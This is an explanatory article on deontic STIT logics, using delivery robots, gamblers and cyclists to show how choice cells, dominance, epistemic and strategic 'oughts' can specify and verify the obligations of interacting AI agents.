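# STIT logics for specifying and verifying the obligations of interacting AI agents

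## Agents, choices and branching time

STIT ("seeing to it that") logics are formal languages for describing what agents bring about through their choices. The basic formula, [a]φ, means that agent a's current choice guarantees that the statement φ is true, whatever anyone else does. Philosophers developed these logics in the 1980s and 1990s to reason about action, ability and omission in a world with an open future. Deontic STIT logics, which deal with duty and permission, add operators for what an agent ought to guarantee, and they have found uses outside philosophy. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) expresses legal duties and powers in such a logic. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) develops one intended to help people design and verify ethical AI.

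In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish between four claims: that something will happen, that an agent can ensure it, that the agent does ensure it, and that the agent ought to ensure it. A small example shows how they differ. Two delivery robots, a and b, stand at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for only one. They choose simultaneously whether to go or wait. The numbers give the value of each outcome, and higher is better.

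| | b goes | b waits |
|---|---|---|
| **a goes** | h1: jam, value 0 | h2: a gets through, value 10 |
| **a waits** | h3: b gets through, value 10 | h4: nobody moves, value 4 |

Suppose that robot a goes and robot b waits. There will be no jam, but a does not ensure this, because b might have gone too. Robot b does ensure it, because if b waits there will be no jam whatever a does. Robot a could also have ensured it by waiting.

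Determining whether a ought to have ensured it also requires some ranking of a's actions, such as the dominance ordering that Horty (1996) took from decision theory in *Agency and obligation*. Possibility alone is too weak a basis for a duty. In an example from *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026), a lunar eclipse can happen, but no agent has a choice that would guarantee one, so it is odd to hold that anybody ought to bring one about.

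### Moments, histories and choice cells

A STIT model starts from a tree of moments, ordered from earlier to later. The tree branches only towards the future, so every moment has one past and possibly many futures. A history is one complete branch, representing a full course of events. Several histories can pass through the same moment, so "there will be a jam" has no truth value at a moment alone. Logicians therefore evaluate every formula at a pair m/h, where m is a moment and h is a history that passes through it.

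In the corridor, four histories pass through the moment m at which the robots choose:

```
        ┌── h1   both go       jam              value 0
        ├── h2   only a goes   a gets through   value 10
  m ────┤
        ├── h3   only b goes   b gets through   value 10
        └── h4   both wait     nobody moves     value 4

  a's choice cells:   go = {h1, h2}    wait = {h3, h4}
  b's choice cells:   go = {h1, h3}    wait = {h2, h4}
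```

An agent acts by narrowing down the histories. At each moment, the model divides the histories through that moment into choice cells for each agent, one for each action open to it. Every history falls into exactly one of that agent's cells. When agent a goes, histories h1 and h2 remain open, and a cannot determine which of them comes about. The formal language has no names for actions, and a choice need not be deliberate. Ramírez Abarca counts unthinkingly raising one's arm as a choice. This suits robots well, since the modeller can leave open whether they have intentions.

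An agent with nothing to decide at a moment has a single cell, which contains every history through that moment. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, suggested that most of us may be in this position most of the time, and certainly when asleep. A modeller also uses single cells to represent agents who act in turn. If agent a acts first and agent b second, only a has more than one cell at the first moment, and only b does at the moments that follow.

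Two conditions restrict the cells. The first, independence of choices, requires that any selection of one cell per agent have at least one history in common. In the corridor, this means that the table has no empty boxes, so neither robot can take away an option that the other has at the same moment. The university course notes *Session 9* give an example: if Tim could now see to it that he dances with Tom, then Tom could not at the same moment see to it that he does not dance with Tim. The same restriction applies to an interlock, a device that shuts b out once a has entered. Its effect cannot be simultaneous with a's choice, so it must come at a later moment in the model, when b has fewer cells.

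The second condition, no choice between undivided histories, means that no agent can choose now between two histories that still run together at some later moment. Suppose the corridor is extended so that, after a has gone through, b reaches a second moment m′ at which it either follows or turns back. The diagram's h2 then becomes two histories that divide at m′. Both lie in b's "wait" cell at m, and nothing b does at m selects one of them. As Boudou and Lorini (2018) explain in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, an agent that can choose between two histories later does not have that choice in the present. A robot may plan to turn back, but its present choice does not guarantee that it will. If the designer wants the choice at m to bind the choice at m′, the model has to include this as a smaller set of cells at m′.

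### What the operators mean

With the tree and the cells in place, the truth conditions are short. At a moment m on a history h:

- □φ ("φ is settled") is true when φ is true at m on every history through m.
- ◇φ ("φ is possible") is true when φ is true at m on at least one history through m.
- Xφ ("next, φ") is true when φ is true at the next moment along h.
- [a]φ, the Chellas stit or cstit, is true when φ is true at m on every history in the same choice cell of a as h.
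- [a dstit: φ], the deliberative stit, is true when [a]φ is true and φ is false at m on at least one history through m.
- [J]φ, for a group J, is true when φ is true at m on every history that shares a cell with h for every member of J.

The group's choice is thus the intersection of its members' choices. If a goes and b waits, the pair's cell is the intersection of {h1, h2} and {h2, h4}, which is {h2}. A group without members rules out no histories, so *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* (Herzig and Schwarzentruber, 2008) treats the stit operator of the empty group as equivalent to □.

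Whether a statement is settled depends on the moment. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) uses the day of the week as an example. If it is Tuesday, no agent has a choice that would make it another day. In Boudou and Lorini's version of the logic, the truth of an elementary statement depends only on the moment, so every elementary fact about the present is settled and choices affect only what comes after. Statements about outcomes in the corridor therefore need the operator X. "Robot a ensures that there will be no jam" becomes [a]X¬jam, where ¬ means "not".

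The following table lists the histories on which each of five statements about the next moment is true, and the histories on which someone ensures it in the sense of cstit.

| At the next moment | True on | a ensures it on | b ensures it on | The pair ensures it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| there is no jam | h2, h3, h4 | h3, h4 | h2, h4 | h2, h3, h4 |
| some robot has entered | h1, h2, h3 | h1, h2 | h1, h3 | h1, h2, h3 |
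| exactly one robot gets through | h2, h3 | none | none | h2, h3 |
| there is a jam | h1 | none | none | h1 |
| the corridor is one robot wide | all | all | all | all |

The third row matters most for the theory of obligation. The best outcomes are those in which exactly one robot gets through, which the pair can guarantee but neither robot can guarantee alone. *Session 9* has a similar case, in which a seminar is certain to be great only if the professor prepares it and the student studies for it. In the robot example, the pair ensures everything that happens, because each joint choice leaves a single history. If the model included chance, or a third robot outside the group, a joint choice would leave several histories, and the pair would no longer ensure everything that happens.

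The fourth row shows why the position of a negation matters when writing rules. Suppose the designer wants to forbid jams and writes that a must not see to it that there is a jam, which requires ¬[a]Xjam. Robot a satisfies this rule on all four histories, including h1, because it never brings about a jam on its own, so the rule constrains nothing. Moving the negation inside gives [a]X¬jam, which requires a to ensure that there is no jam whatever b does, and a can do this only by waiting. Belnap made this point against deontic logicians who asked whether a prohibition is the same as an obligation not to do something. He argued that the question is ill-formed until one says where the "not" goes, because the negation of a stit sentence is in general not equivalent to any stit sentence.

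The last row shows the difference between cstit and dstit. Under cstit, both robots ensure that the corridor is one robot wide, because it is so on every history. *Session 9* makes the same observation about rain, noting that when it is settled that it rains, every agent "sees to it" that it rains. The deliberative stit excludes such cases by requiring that φ could have failed. Each operator can be defined from the other using □, so choosing one loses no expressive power, but they obey different laws. If a waits, then a deliberately sees to it that the corridor is one robot wide and free of a jam. It does not follow that a deliberately sees to it that the corridor is one robot wide. A program that splits compound achievements into their parts would therefore be correct for cstit but not for dstit.

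STIT logics can also express omissions. An agent a refrains from ensuring φ when it does not ensure φ but could have, written ¬[a]φ ∧ ◇[a]φ. On h2, there is no jam, but robot a refrains from ensuring this.

Ramírez Abarca derives from independence that one agent cannot, within a single moment, make another bring something about unless it was going to be true anyway. Suppose that a sees to it that b sees to it that φ, in symbols [a][b]φ. Then φ is true throughout every cell of b's that overlaps a's chosen cell. By independence, a's cell overlaps all of b's cells, and together these contain every history through m, so φ was already settled at m. A model must therefore represent an AI system that instructs another, or restricts what it can do, as acting first.

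### Choices over time

The operator X refers only to the next moment, so it presupposes that time comes in discrete steps. Temporal versions of the logic add "until", which does not need that assumption, to express duties without a fixed date. The formula φ U ψ is true at m/h when ψ is true at m or at some later moment of h, and φ is true at every moment from m up to, but not including, that moment.

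Rong and Ding use "until" for a borrower who must pay interest every year until the loan is repaid. Their prose and their formal clause put the operator's two arguments in opposite orders, and the loan formula fits only the formal clause. Such a mismatch can easily reverse the meaning of a specification. The definition of φ U ψ also requires ψ to come true eventually, so the formula is false on a history where the borrower pays interest forever and never repays the principal. That is harmless for a loan that the borrower has promised to repay. But for a robot told to stay out of the corridor until an alarm stops, the designer should add the alternative that the alarm never stops and the robot stays out forever.

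Combining X with the other operators shows how one agent's choice can change another's duties. In Rong and Ding's logic, what an agent ought to do at a moment is settled, meaning that it is the same on every history through that moment, so nobody can alter a present duty by a present choice. But a present choice can change duties at the next moment. For example, a buyer who has been offered a phone at a certain price can accept the offer and so see to it that, at the next moment, the buyer ought to hand over the money and the seller ought to hand over the phone. The formula for the buyer's power has the form ◇[a]X(…), with the two duties inside the parentheses.

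Their language has an operator for each single agent and one for the group of all agents, but none for the groups in between. Logicians call a language individual STIT if it has operators for single agents only, and group STIT if it has one for every set of agents. Individual STIT cannot express the corridor's third row, at least directly, because nothing in that language refers to the pair's joint choice.

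### Where the operators came from

Belnap traced the idea of treating action as an operator on whole sentences to Anselm of Canterbury, around 1100. He found the phrase "sees to it that" in a formula Kanger published in 1957, where it already appeared inside an "ought". In Belnap's account, Brian Chellas gave the first explicit semantics in 1969, and von Kutschera had stated nearly all the ideas behind the branching-time version by 1986.

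The word "stit" dates from Belnap and Perloff's 1988 paper "Seeing to it that", as *Stit and the language of agency* (1991) records. Belnap and Perloff argued there that obligations, commands and promises take as their objects only sentences that can be paraphrased with "sees to it that", even when the surface grammar hides this. Their operator, the "achievement" stit, is true now if an earlier choice by the agent guaranteed the present fact, and the fact would not have been guaranteed without that choice. In *The deliberative stit*, Horty and Belnap (1995) focused instead on the agent's choice at the present moment, which makes it easier to ask what an agent deciding now should do. The operator called the "Chellas stit" differs from Chellas's own, which, as Herzig and Schwarzentruber note, did without independence. Chellas later discussed his early proposal alongside Belnap and Perloff's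 theories in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*. Belnap, Perloff and Xu collected much of the work in their 2001 book *Facing the Future*, which has chapters on obligation and a part on strategies.

Boudou and Lorini attribute the slow uptake of STIT in computer science partly to these origins, since most logicians in AI are unfamiliar with moments and histories. They reinterpreted the language over concurrent game structures, the graphs of states and joint actions that researchers on multi-agent systems already used. The other obstacle they named was that little was known about the logic's computational properties.

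### Two questions about a specification

A specification in STIT is a formula, or several formulas joined by "and". It is satisfiable if it is true at some moment on some history of at least one model. Model checking tests whether it is true in a model the user supplies.

A designer needs the first question answered because reasonable-sounding requirements can contradict each other. Suppose robot a must always be able to ensure that the corridor is empty at the next moment, and robot b must always be able to ensure that it is itself in the corridor at the next moment. Each requirement is easy to satisfy alone, but together they are unsatisfiable, because independence would provide a history on which both robots use their powers and the corridor is both empty and occupied. The designer has to drop one guarantee or give the robots their powers at different moments. The same test also shows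 what a specification implies, since φ follows from it exactly when the specification together with ¬φ is unsatisfiable.

The requirement that a can ensure that exactly one robot gets through, ◇[a]Xone, is satisfiable. For instance, it is true in a model in which b has broken down and can only wait. But it is false in the corridor, as the third row of the table shows. Consistency tests will never reveal this, because they check whether some model satisfies the requirement, not whether this particular system does.

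The two tasks also call for different methods. Satisfiability ranges over infinitely many possible models, so a program cannot check them one by one. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* instead gives a procedure that searches for a proof and detects when the search has begun to loop. A model checker works through a single given structure. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) takes this second approach. It translates the decision problem facing a learning agent into a finite STIT model and evaluates the agent's obligations at moments and histories of that model. The result therefore depends on the accuracy of the translation. For example, ◇[a]Xone would hold in a model of the corridor that omitted b's option to go, even though two real robots could still jam.

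## What a single agent ought to ensure

Most deontic logicians have treated "ought" as a claim about how the world should be. In their standard logic, Oφ means that it ought to be the case that φ, and is true when φ holds in every ideal world. Horty extended this idea to branching time by giving each history a numerical value. When finitely many histories pass through a moment, Oφ is true there if φ is true on all those with the highest value.

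One simple way to formalize "agent a ought to ensure φ" is as O[a]φ, "it ought to be that a ensures φ". Horty called this the Meinong/Chisholm analysis and rejected it because of a gambling problem, which Ramírez Abarca retells with a gambler named Nikolai. Nikolai has 5 roubles. He can keep them or stake them on a bet that will leave him with either 10 roubles or nothing, and he can't influence which. If money is the only value, the best history is the one on which he bets and wins. On that history he sees to it that he bets, so it ought to be that Nikolai bets. Under the analysis, he therefore ought to bet, even though he may lose everything. The losing history lies in the same choice cell as the winning one, but it doesn't affect the result.

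### From values to obligations

Horty's alternative, the dominance ought, ranks actions instead of histories. The definition has five steps:

1. Every history has a value.
2. One set of histories is at least as good as another if each history in the first has at least the value of each history in the second.
3. A background state for agent a is a combination of choices by all the other agents, that is, the intersection of one choice cell for each of them.
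4. An action K′ is at least as good as K if this is so within every background state. K′ dominates K if, in addition, K is not at least as good as K′.
5. Agent a ought to ensure φ, written ⊙[a]φ, if φ is true on every history in every undominated action.

Another of Ramírez Abarca's examples shows why the third step is necessary. Nikolai and Dolokhov each put a coin on a table. The house pays 10 roubles if both coins show heads, 5 if only Nikolai's does, 9 if only Dolokhov's does, and 4 if neither does. If we compare Nikolai's two actions as wholes, heads (10 or 5) is not at least as good as tails (9 or 4), because 5 is less than 9. But whatever Dolokhov does, heads earns one rouble more than tails. Decision theorists call this sure-thing reasoning. It is sound only if Nikolai's choice has no effect on Dolokhov's, and the independence condition on STIT models guarantees that every background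 state remains possible whichever action Nikolai takes.

In the original bet, Nikolai is the only agent, so there is just one background state. Betting can yield 10 or 0, and keeping the money yields 5. Neither action dominates the other, so he is neither obligated to bet nor obligated to refrain.

If an agent has infinitely many actions, every action may be dominated by another. Horty's general definition covers this case. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021), which applies the logic to self-driving cars, instead assumes finitely many actions, so at least one is undominated.

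Here are the corridor's values again, arranged by background state for robot a:

| Background state | a goes | a waits |
|---|---|---|
| b goes | 0 | 10 |
| b waits | 10 | 4 |

For robot a, waiting is the better action if b goes, and going is better if b waits, so both actions are undominated. Robot a therefore ought to ensure only what is true on all four histories, such as that the corridor is one robot wide. This means a has no substantive obligation, and by symmetry neither does b. Yet it ought to be that exactly one robot gets through, because that happens on both of the best histories.

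If the value of both robots waiting is raised from 4 to 10, a's two actions are equally good when b waits, and waiting is better when b goes. Waiting therefore dominates going, so robot a ought to wait. This means it ought to ensure that there is no jam (⊙[a]X¬jam). Under the Meinong/Chisholm analysis, however, O[a]X¬jam is false, because history h2 is still among the best, and on h2 robot a goes and does not ensure that there is no jam. The analysis can therefore leave out a duty that an agent should have, as well as add one that it should not, as in Nikolai's case.

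### Permissions and conditional obligations

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define permission as the absence of a contrary obligation, so P[a]φ is true when ⊙[a]¬φ is false. They explain this as meaning that a can ensure φ without violating any obligation, but the formula requires only that some undominated action leave φ possible. In the original corridor, going is undominated and may lead to a jam, so a is permitted a jam even though it cannot ensure one. The two readings give the same result for "the robot may enter", because entering is entirely up to a. Where the outcome also depends on other agents, a designer who wants the stronger reading should require an undominated action that guarantees φ.

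A conditional obligation, ⊙([a]φ/ψ), means that a ought to ensure φ given ψ. To evaluate it, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas keep only the actions compatible with ψ and rank them by comparing only the histories on which ψ is true. In the original corridor, let ψ be that b stays out at the next moment. Then only h2 and h4 count, and entering has a value of 10 while waiting has a value of 4, so a ought to enter. Given that b enters, a ought to wait.

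This differs from the plain conditional "if b stays out, then a ought to enter". The "ought" there still compares all four histories, so the conditional is false on h2 and h4, where b stays out and a has no substantive obligation. Robot a also cannot reason by cases to an unconditional duty, even though b will either enter or stay out and a has a conditional duty for each case.

In this definition, the condition limits which histories the ranking compares, but the best action must still guarantee φ on all its histories, including those where the condition fails. Given that b stays out, a ought to enter. But it is false that, under the same condition, a ought to ensure that exactly one robot gets through, because if a enters, b might enter too and cause a jam. A designer who wants this second obligation has to change the definition's final clause so that it requires φ only on the histories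 that meet the condition.

### Ideal choices in place of values

Once the actions are ranked, only the set of undominated ones matters. The models in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* therefore leave out values and give each agent a set of ideal worlds. The "worlds" correspond to the histories through a single moment, and each agent's choice cells divide them up as before. An agent's ideal set must not be empty, and if it contains a world, it must contain that world's entire cell, so it amounts to a set of ideal choices. An agent ought to ensure φ when φ is true at all its ideal worlds.

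In the paper's example, Jade and Kai are cycling towards each other, and each can keep left or right. They avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right. If values depended only on whether they collide, dominance would give neither an obligation. But UK traffic law requires cyclists to keep left, and the modeller can encode this rule directly by making left the ideal choice for each cyclist.

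These conditions also yield the principle that ought implies can, ⊙[a]φ → ◇[a]φ. Suppose agent a ought to ensure φ. At least one world is ideal for a, so every world in the same cell is ideal too, and φ is true throughout that cell. Agent a can therefore guarantee φ by choosing this cell. So once a jam has become inevitable, agent a no longer has a duty to prevent it.

van Berkel and Lyon distinguish ten principles that philosophers have put forward under the name "ought implies can". The dominance ought gives the one they call ability, which requires that some available choice guarantee what the agent ought to ensure. Ability does not rule out empty duties, such as the duty to ensure that the corridor is one robot wide. To exclude these, van Berkel and Lyon define two stricter kinds of obligation. The weaker adds that φ might turn out false, and the stronger adds that the agent could itself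 ensure that φ is false.

The stronger kind of obligation is too restrictive for safety rules. In the corridor where it is worth 10 for both robots to wait, a ought to prevent a jam. This is an obligation of the weaker kind because a jam is possible, but not of the stronger kind because a cannot cause a jam on its own. The same holds for b, so if only the stronger kind counted, the two robots could jam without either having had a duty to prevent it.

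### What the agent does not know

The dominance ought depends on the facts, whether or not the agent can find them out. This causes trouble when another agent has already acted out of sight, as in three puzzles posed by Horty. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) presents them with payoffs in euros. One agent places a coin heads up or tails up and hides it. A second agent, the bettor, may then bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet.

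| | Right bet | Wrong bet | No bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First puzzle | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Second puzzle | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Third puzzle | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An agent knows φ when φ is true at every moment and history that it cannot distinguish from the actual one. In the first puzzle, the bettor ought to bet on heads if the coin shows heads, and on tails if it shows tails. It ought to bet either way, so it knows that it ought to bet, even though it does not know which bet is right and could keep 5 for certain by not betting. In the second puzzle, not betting is the only sure way to get 10, but the right bet also yields 10, so the dominance ought does not require the bettor to abstain. In the third, the bettor knows that it ought to win but has no action by which it would knowingly win.

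Horty's solution groups actions into action types. Betting on heads when the coin shows heads and betting on heads when it shows tails are two instances of one type. An epistemic ought ranks types instead of instances. One type is at least as good as another only if its instance is at least as good at every moment the agent cannot tell apart from the present one. In the second puzzle, not betting dominates both bets under this ranking, so the bettor ought to abstain. In the first, no type dominates another, so the obligation to bet disappears.

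Ramírez Abarca and Broersen obtain the same results without types. They call the dominance ought "objective" and add a "subjective" ought. In their account, indistinguishability holds between pairs of a moment and a history, so a bet on heads at one moment is linked to a bet on heads at the other. An action's epistemic cluster at another moment is the set of histories there that the agent cannot distinguish from those in the action. The subjective ranking compares these clusters at every moment that might be the actual one. The account also requires that an agent never knows more than its own action guarantees, and that if it cannot tell two moments apart, every history through one has a counterpart through the other. It follows that an agent can knowingly ensure whatever it subjectively ought to ensure, and that it always knows its subjective obligations.

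In the third puzzle, they mistakenly list not betting among the subjectively best actions. Not betting pays 0 in every case, while each bet pays 10 in one case and 0 in the other. By their own definition, both bets dominate not betting, so the bettor subjectively ought to bet. Their main conclusion still holds, since the bettor has no subjective obligation to win.

There are two arguments for doing without types. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that in Horty's models an agent's knowledge depends only on the moment, so that in the ordinary sense of "know" it never knows which action it is taking. Types also make it harder to write down a finite list of axioms. However, Ramírez Abarca later proved that any model with types can be converted into one without them in which epistemic oughts become subjective oughts. The converted model still records which bets count as the same action, but in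 its indistinguishability relation. For a robot with a fixed list of commands, types may well be easier to write down than that relation.

Neither version uses probabilities. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds an ought based on belief, under which an agent ought to ensure a result if every action with the highest expected value guarantees it. Suppose that in the first puzzle the coin shows heads, but the bettor thinks there is an 80% chance of tails, whichever bet it makes. Betting on heads then has an expected value of 2, betting on tails 8, and not betting 5.

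| Kind of ought | What the bettor ought to do in the first puzzle |
|---|---|
| Objective (dominance) | bet on heads |
| Epistemic (Horty) | no obligation either way |
| Subjective | no obligation either way |
| Based on belief | bet on tails |

So specifying only that an agent "ought" to do something is ambiguous, because different senses of "ought" can give opposite instructions. The objective sense suits judging an action afterwards, when all the facts are known, but an agent choosing an action needs one of the other senses.

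The 2021 paper applies this to a medical case. A patient has eaten an hour before admission, but a mistake in the chart leads the anaesthetist to believe his stomach is empty. She gives an anaesthetic that is deadly on a full stomach, and the patient dies. Objectively, she ought to have withheld it. Subjectively, she had no obligation either way, since giving the drug is better if the stomach is empty and worse if it is full. Based on her beliefs, she ought to have given it, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen offer as a reason to excuse her.

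Their values for this case are 1 for a patient ready for surgery, 0 for no anaesthetic and −1 for a death. With these values, anyone more than 50% sure that the patient has fasted ought to give a possibly fatal drug. A lower value for death would raise that threshold, whereas it made no difference under dominance, which uses only the order of the values. A designer who uses the new ought must therefore choose the sizes of the values as well as their order.

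Their method of calculating expected value also has a problem. It conditions the probabilities on the agent's information, including the action the agent is taking, so the agent's beliefs about the background can change with its own choice. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe a variant in which the anaesthetist subjectively ought to give the drug but, on her beliefs, ought to withhold it. If the patient has fasted, giving the drug is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1. If the patient has eaten, both are worth 0. Withholding can have the higher expected value only if she thinks the patient is more than twice as likely to have fasted when she withholds the drug as when she gives it. But her decision cannot change what the patient ate. A designer can exclude such cases by requiring that an agent's beliefs about what has already happened not vary with its present action.

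### One value function for every agent

All these oughts except those in the relational models use a single value function for all agents. Horty left open whether a history's value is the total of everyone's welfare, an average, or something that takes distribution into account, but it is not one agent's preference. A single function looks like a poor fit for robots that belong to competing firms.

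*A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) contains a partial reply. The values are the same for all agents, but the obligations differ because the agents have different choice cells. In the corridor example, suppose a's delivery is urgent, so that the value is 10 if only a goes, 0 if there is a jam, and 4 if a waits, whatever b does. For b, waiting dominates going, so b ought to wait. For a, neither action dominates the other, so a has no substantive obligation.

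The same paper gives a way to turn relational models into models with values while preserving the truth of every formula, so one shared value function can match even obligations that come from a traffic code. For the cyclists, the function can give each history one point for every cyclist who keeps left. Keeping left then dominates for both, but a collision, in which one of them keeps left, scores 1, while passing safely on the right scores 0. With any value function, for Jade to have a duty to keep left whatever Kai does, keeping left must be at least as good as keeping right even when Kai keeps right, which is exactly when keeping left causes a collision.

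So the shared function does not limit which obligations the logic can express at a moment, but its values may measure compliance with rules instead of harm. If a designer bases the values on harm, the duty to keep left will not follow. Ramírez Abarca notes that Kooi and Tamminga have given each agent its own values. That suits competing firms better, though an obligation derived from an agent's own payoff is hard to distinguish from self-interest.

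### When dominance gives no guidance

In the original corridor, the dominance ought did not require either robot to take a particular action. That would remain true if the outcome where both wait were worth 9.99 instead of 4, or if a jam were worth minus a million. As long as each action is better than the other in some background state, neither dominates, however large the differences in value.

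One defence is that this is the right answer to a narrow question. Neither robot can guarantee a good result alone, so the missing duty may belong to the pair, or to a plan that covers several steps. A rule of the road can also settle the matter, as it does for the cyclists. But the defence fails when only one agent is left to act, as in the well-known Miners Paradox, which Ramírez Abarca discusses. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and a rescuer does not know which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. Most people think the rescuer should block neither. The objective ought requires blocking the shaft where the miners are. The subjective ought gives no obligation, because blocking either shaft might save one more life than blocking neither. Only the ought based on belief requires blocking neither, and it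 does so whenever the rescuer considers each shaft less than 90% likely to hold the miners.

Expected value therefore settles these cases for a single decision maker, and researchers have used it for learning agents in Markov decision processes. With two agents, it can lead to bad outcomes. Suppose each robot in the original corridor thinks the other will go with probability q, regardless of its own choice. Going has an expected value of 10(1 − q) and waiting has 4 + 6q, so a robot ought to go if q is below 3/8 and wait if q is above it. If both robots put q at 1/4, both ought to go, and they cause the jam by doing so. If both put it at 1/2, both ought to wait, and neither moves.

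## Obligations that run over several steps

In most of the examples so far, each agent has made only one choice. When an agent makes several in a row, its present choice leaves the later ones open. Its present choice cell contains histories for every later choice still available to it, so the agent ensures a result now only if the result will follow whatever the agent does later.

Suppose a dispatcher offers a robot a delivery job. If the robot declines, a slower substitute does the job. If the robot accepts, it later chooses whether to finish the job or drop it.

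```
  m1 ──┬── decline ─────────────────── h1   value 5
       │
       └── accept ─── m2 ──┬─ finish ── h2   value 10
                           └─ drop ──── h3   value 0
```

At m1, the robot's choice cells are {h1} for declining and {h2, h3} for accepting. On h2, the robot accepts and later finishes, but it does not ensure at m1 that it will finish, because the same cell contains h3, on which it does not finish. It ensures that it will finish only at m2.

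The dominance ought has the same limitation. Accepting leads to 10 or 0 and declining to 5, so neither action dominates the other and the robot has no duty to accept. Nikolai's bet has the same payoffs, but the absence of a duty seemed right there because Nikolai could not influence whether he won. The robot, however, decides what happens at m2.

Horty (2001), in *Strategic Oughts*, separated the two cases by ranking strategies instead of single actions. A strategy assigns to each moment an action available there. An agent strategically ought to bring about whatever every optimal strategy guarantees. If we ignore plans for m2 that declining makes irrelevant, the robot has three strategies: decline (5), accept and finish (10), and accept and drop (0). Only the second is optimal, so the robot strategically ought to accept and finish. Nikolai has no later choice to plan, so he still has no duty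 to bet.

### What the agent could do and what it would do

Now suppose that the robot could finish the job but would drop it if it accepted. Should it still accept? Moral philosophers know this problem from Professor Procrastinate, a case that Holly Smith published in 1978 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) retells. A student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. Although she could write the review, she would not do so if she agreed, and the student would get no job.

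Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would lead to a better outcome than agreeing would.

| | Value of accepting | Value of declining | Verdict on a robot that would drop the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary dominance | 10 or 0 | 5 | no duty either way |
| Actualism | 0 | 5 | decline |
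| Possibilism, strategic ought | 10 | 5 | accept and finish |

The main argument against actualism is that it excuses agents too easily, since being ready to behave badly later cancels a duty now. Simple versions also produce duties that an agent cannot jointly fulfil. Agreeing and reviewing leads to a better outcome than declining, so the professor ought to agree and review. But declining leads to a better outcome than merely agreeing, so she also ought to decline. Some actualists have reformulated the view to avoid this conflict.

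Critics of possibilism point out that an agent who starts to do what the theory requires may bring about the worst outcome. Even if losing the job would drive the student to suicide, possibilism still requires the professor to agree. A friend who knew her habits would surely advise her to decline. Possibilists reply that the friend also has a duty to do the best thing available, which may mean giving false advice. Fred Feldman compares this to the case of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should not tell him to turn right.

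Possibilists also distinguish unconditional from conditional duties. The professor ought to agree and write the review, but given that she won't write it, she ought to decline. The conditional ought from the previous section can express this. Only h1 and h3 satisfy the condition that the robot does not finish the job. Under that condition, declining is worth 5 and accepting 0, so the robot ought to decline. This is consistent with its strategic duty to accept and finish.

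Actualism is harder to state in STIT because both h2 and h3 pass through m2, and if the robot declines, nothing in the model determines which would have come about. According to the encyclopedia, writers on the debate usually assume that such facts exist, though the debate does not depend on this assumption. *Probabilism* defends a third position, designed for an open future. As a simple illustration, if the robot finishes accepted jobs with probability p, accepting is worth 10p, which exceeds 5 when p is above one half.

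For artificial agents, the right standard depends largely on who is using the verdict. A developer who can still change the robot's code controls both steps, so the developer has no reason to treat dropped jobs as fixed and should use the best plan as the standard. A dispatcher controls only the assignment, and one who knows that the robot drops most of its jobs should rely on the prediction that it will probably drop this one. Smith came to think that a later act is a relevant option only if wanting now to perform it would lead the agent to do so. A robot could meet that condition if it could lock its controller when it accepts a job, so that dropping the job became impossible.

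### Stating that an agent is following a plan

The strategic ought tells us which plan an agent should follow. A specification may also need to state that an agent is following one, which is the purpose of the strategic stit. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define it as follows:

1. A strategy assigns to each moment one or more of the agent's available actions.
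2. A strategy admits a history from m onwards if the history stays within the assigned actions at m and at every later moment.
3. The agent strategically sees to it that φ at m/h if some strategy admits h and φ is true on every history which that strategy admits.

At m1 on h2, the robot strategically sees to it that it finishes the job, because the plan to accept and finish admits only h2.

A moment and a history do not contain enough information to identify an agent's plan, because one history can belong to several plans. Suppose that after a robot accepts a delivery, a van may or may not turn up. If it does, the robot will load the parcel and the van will deliver it. If it doesn't, a careful robot plans to deliver the parcel on foot, and a careless one plans to give up. When the van turns up, both robots behave identically and are on the same history, yet only the careful plan guarantees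 delivery. Under the 2024 definition, both robots strategically see to it that the parcel arrives, because some plan that fits their behaviour guarantees it. If the definition instead required every such plan to guarantee delivery, even the careful robot would not strategically see to it.

Broersen (2010), in *CTL.STIT*, called defining a suitable strategic stit an open problem and proposed adding the missing information by evaluating formulas at a state, a history and a list of strategies, one for each agent. An agent ensures a result if the result holds whenever the state and that agent's strategy are the same, whatever the others' strategies. Under this definition, the careful robot ensures delivery and the careless one does not. A developer who has the controller's code can supply the strategy, but a monitor who sees only the robots' behaviour cannot.

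Broersen's solution gives up the rule of no choice between undivided histories, under which the robot cannot choose between h2 and h3 at m1. The robot can now make that choice at m1 by choosing a whole strategy. This lets a designer write standing instructions such as "whenever the battery is low, the robot ensures that it is next heading for the dock" and state that the robot is carrying them out.

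An agent also has to be able to follow its plan with the information it has. A robot cannot follow the plan "walk if the van has broken down" if it cannot find out whether the van has broken down. Logicians call this the problem of uniform strategies, and Broersen and Herzig's survey *Using STIT theory to talk about strategies* (2015) discusses how operators for knowledge can clarify it.

Obligations are easier to define than the strategic stit because they depend on the agent's optimal strategies rather than the one it is following. In the 2024 logic, an agent strategically ought to ensure φ if φ is true on every history admitted by every optimal strategy. A strategy is optimal if it assigns only optimal actions at every moment. An action's value is the probability-weighted average of the values of the moments it may lead to, and each moment's value is that of the best action available there.

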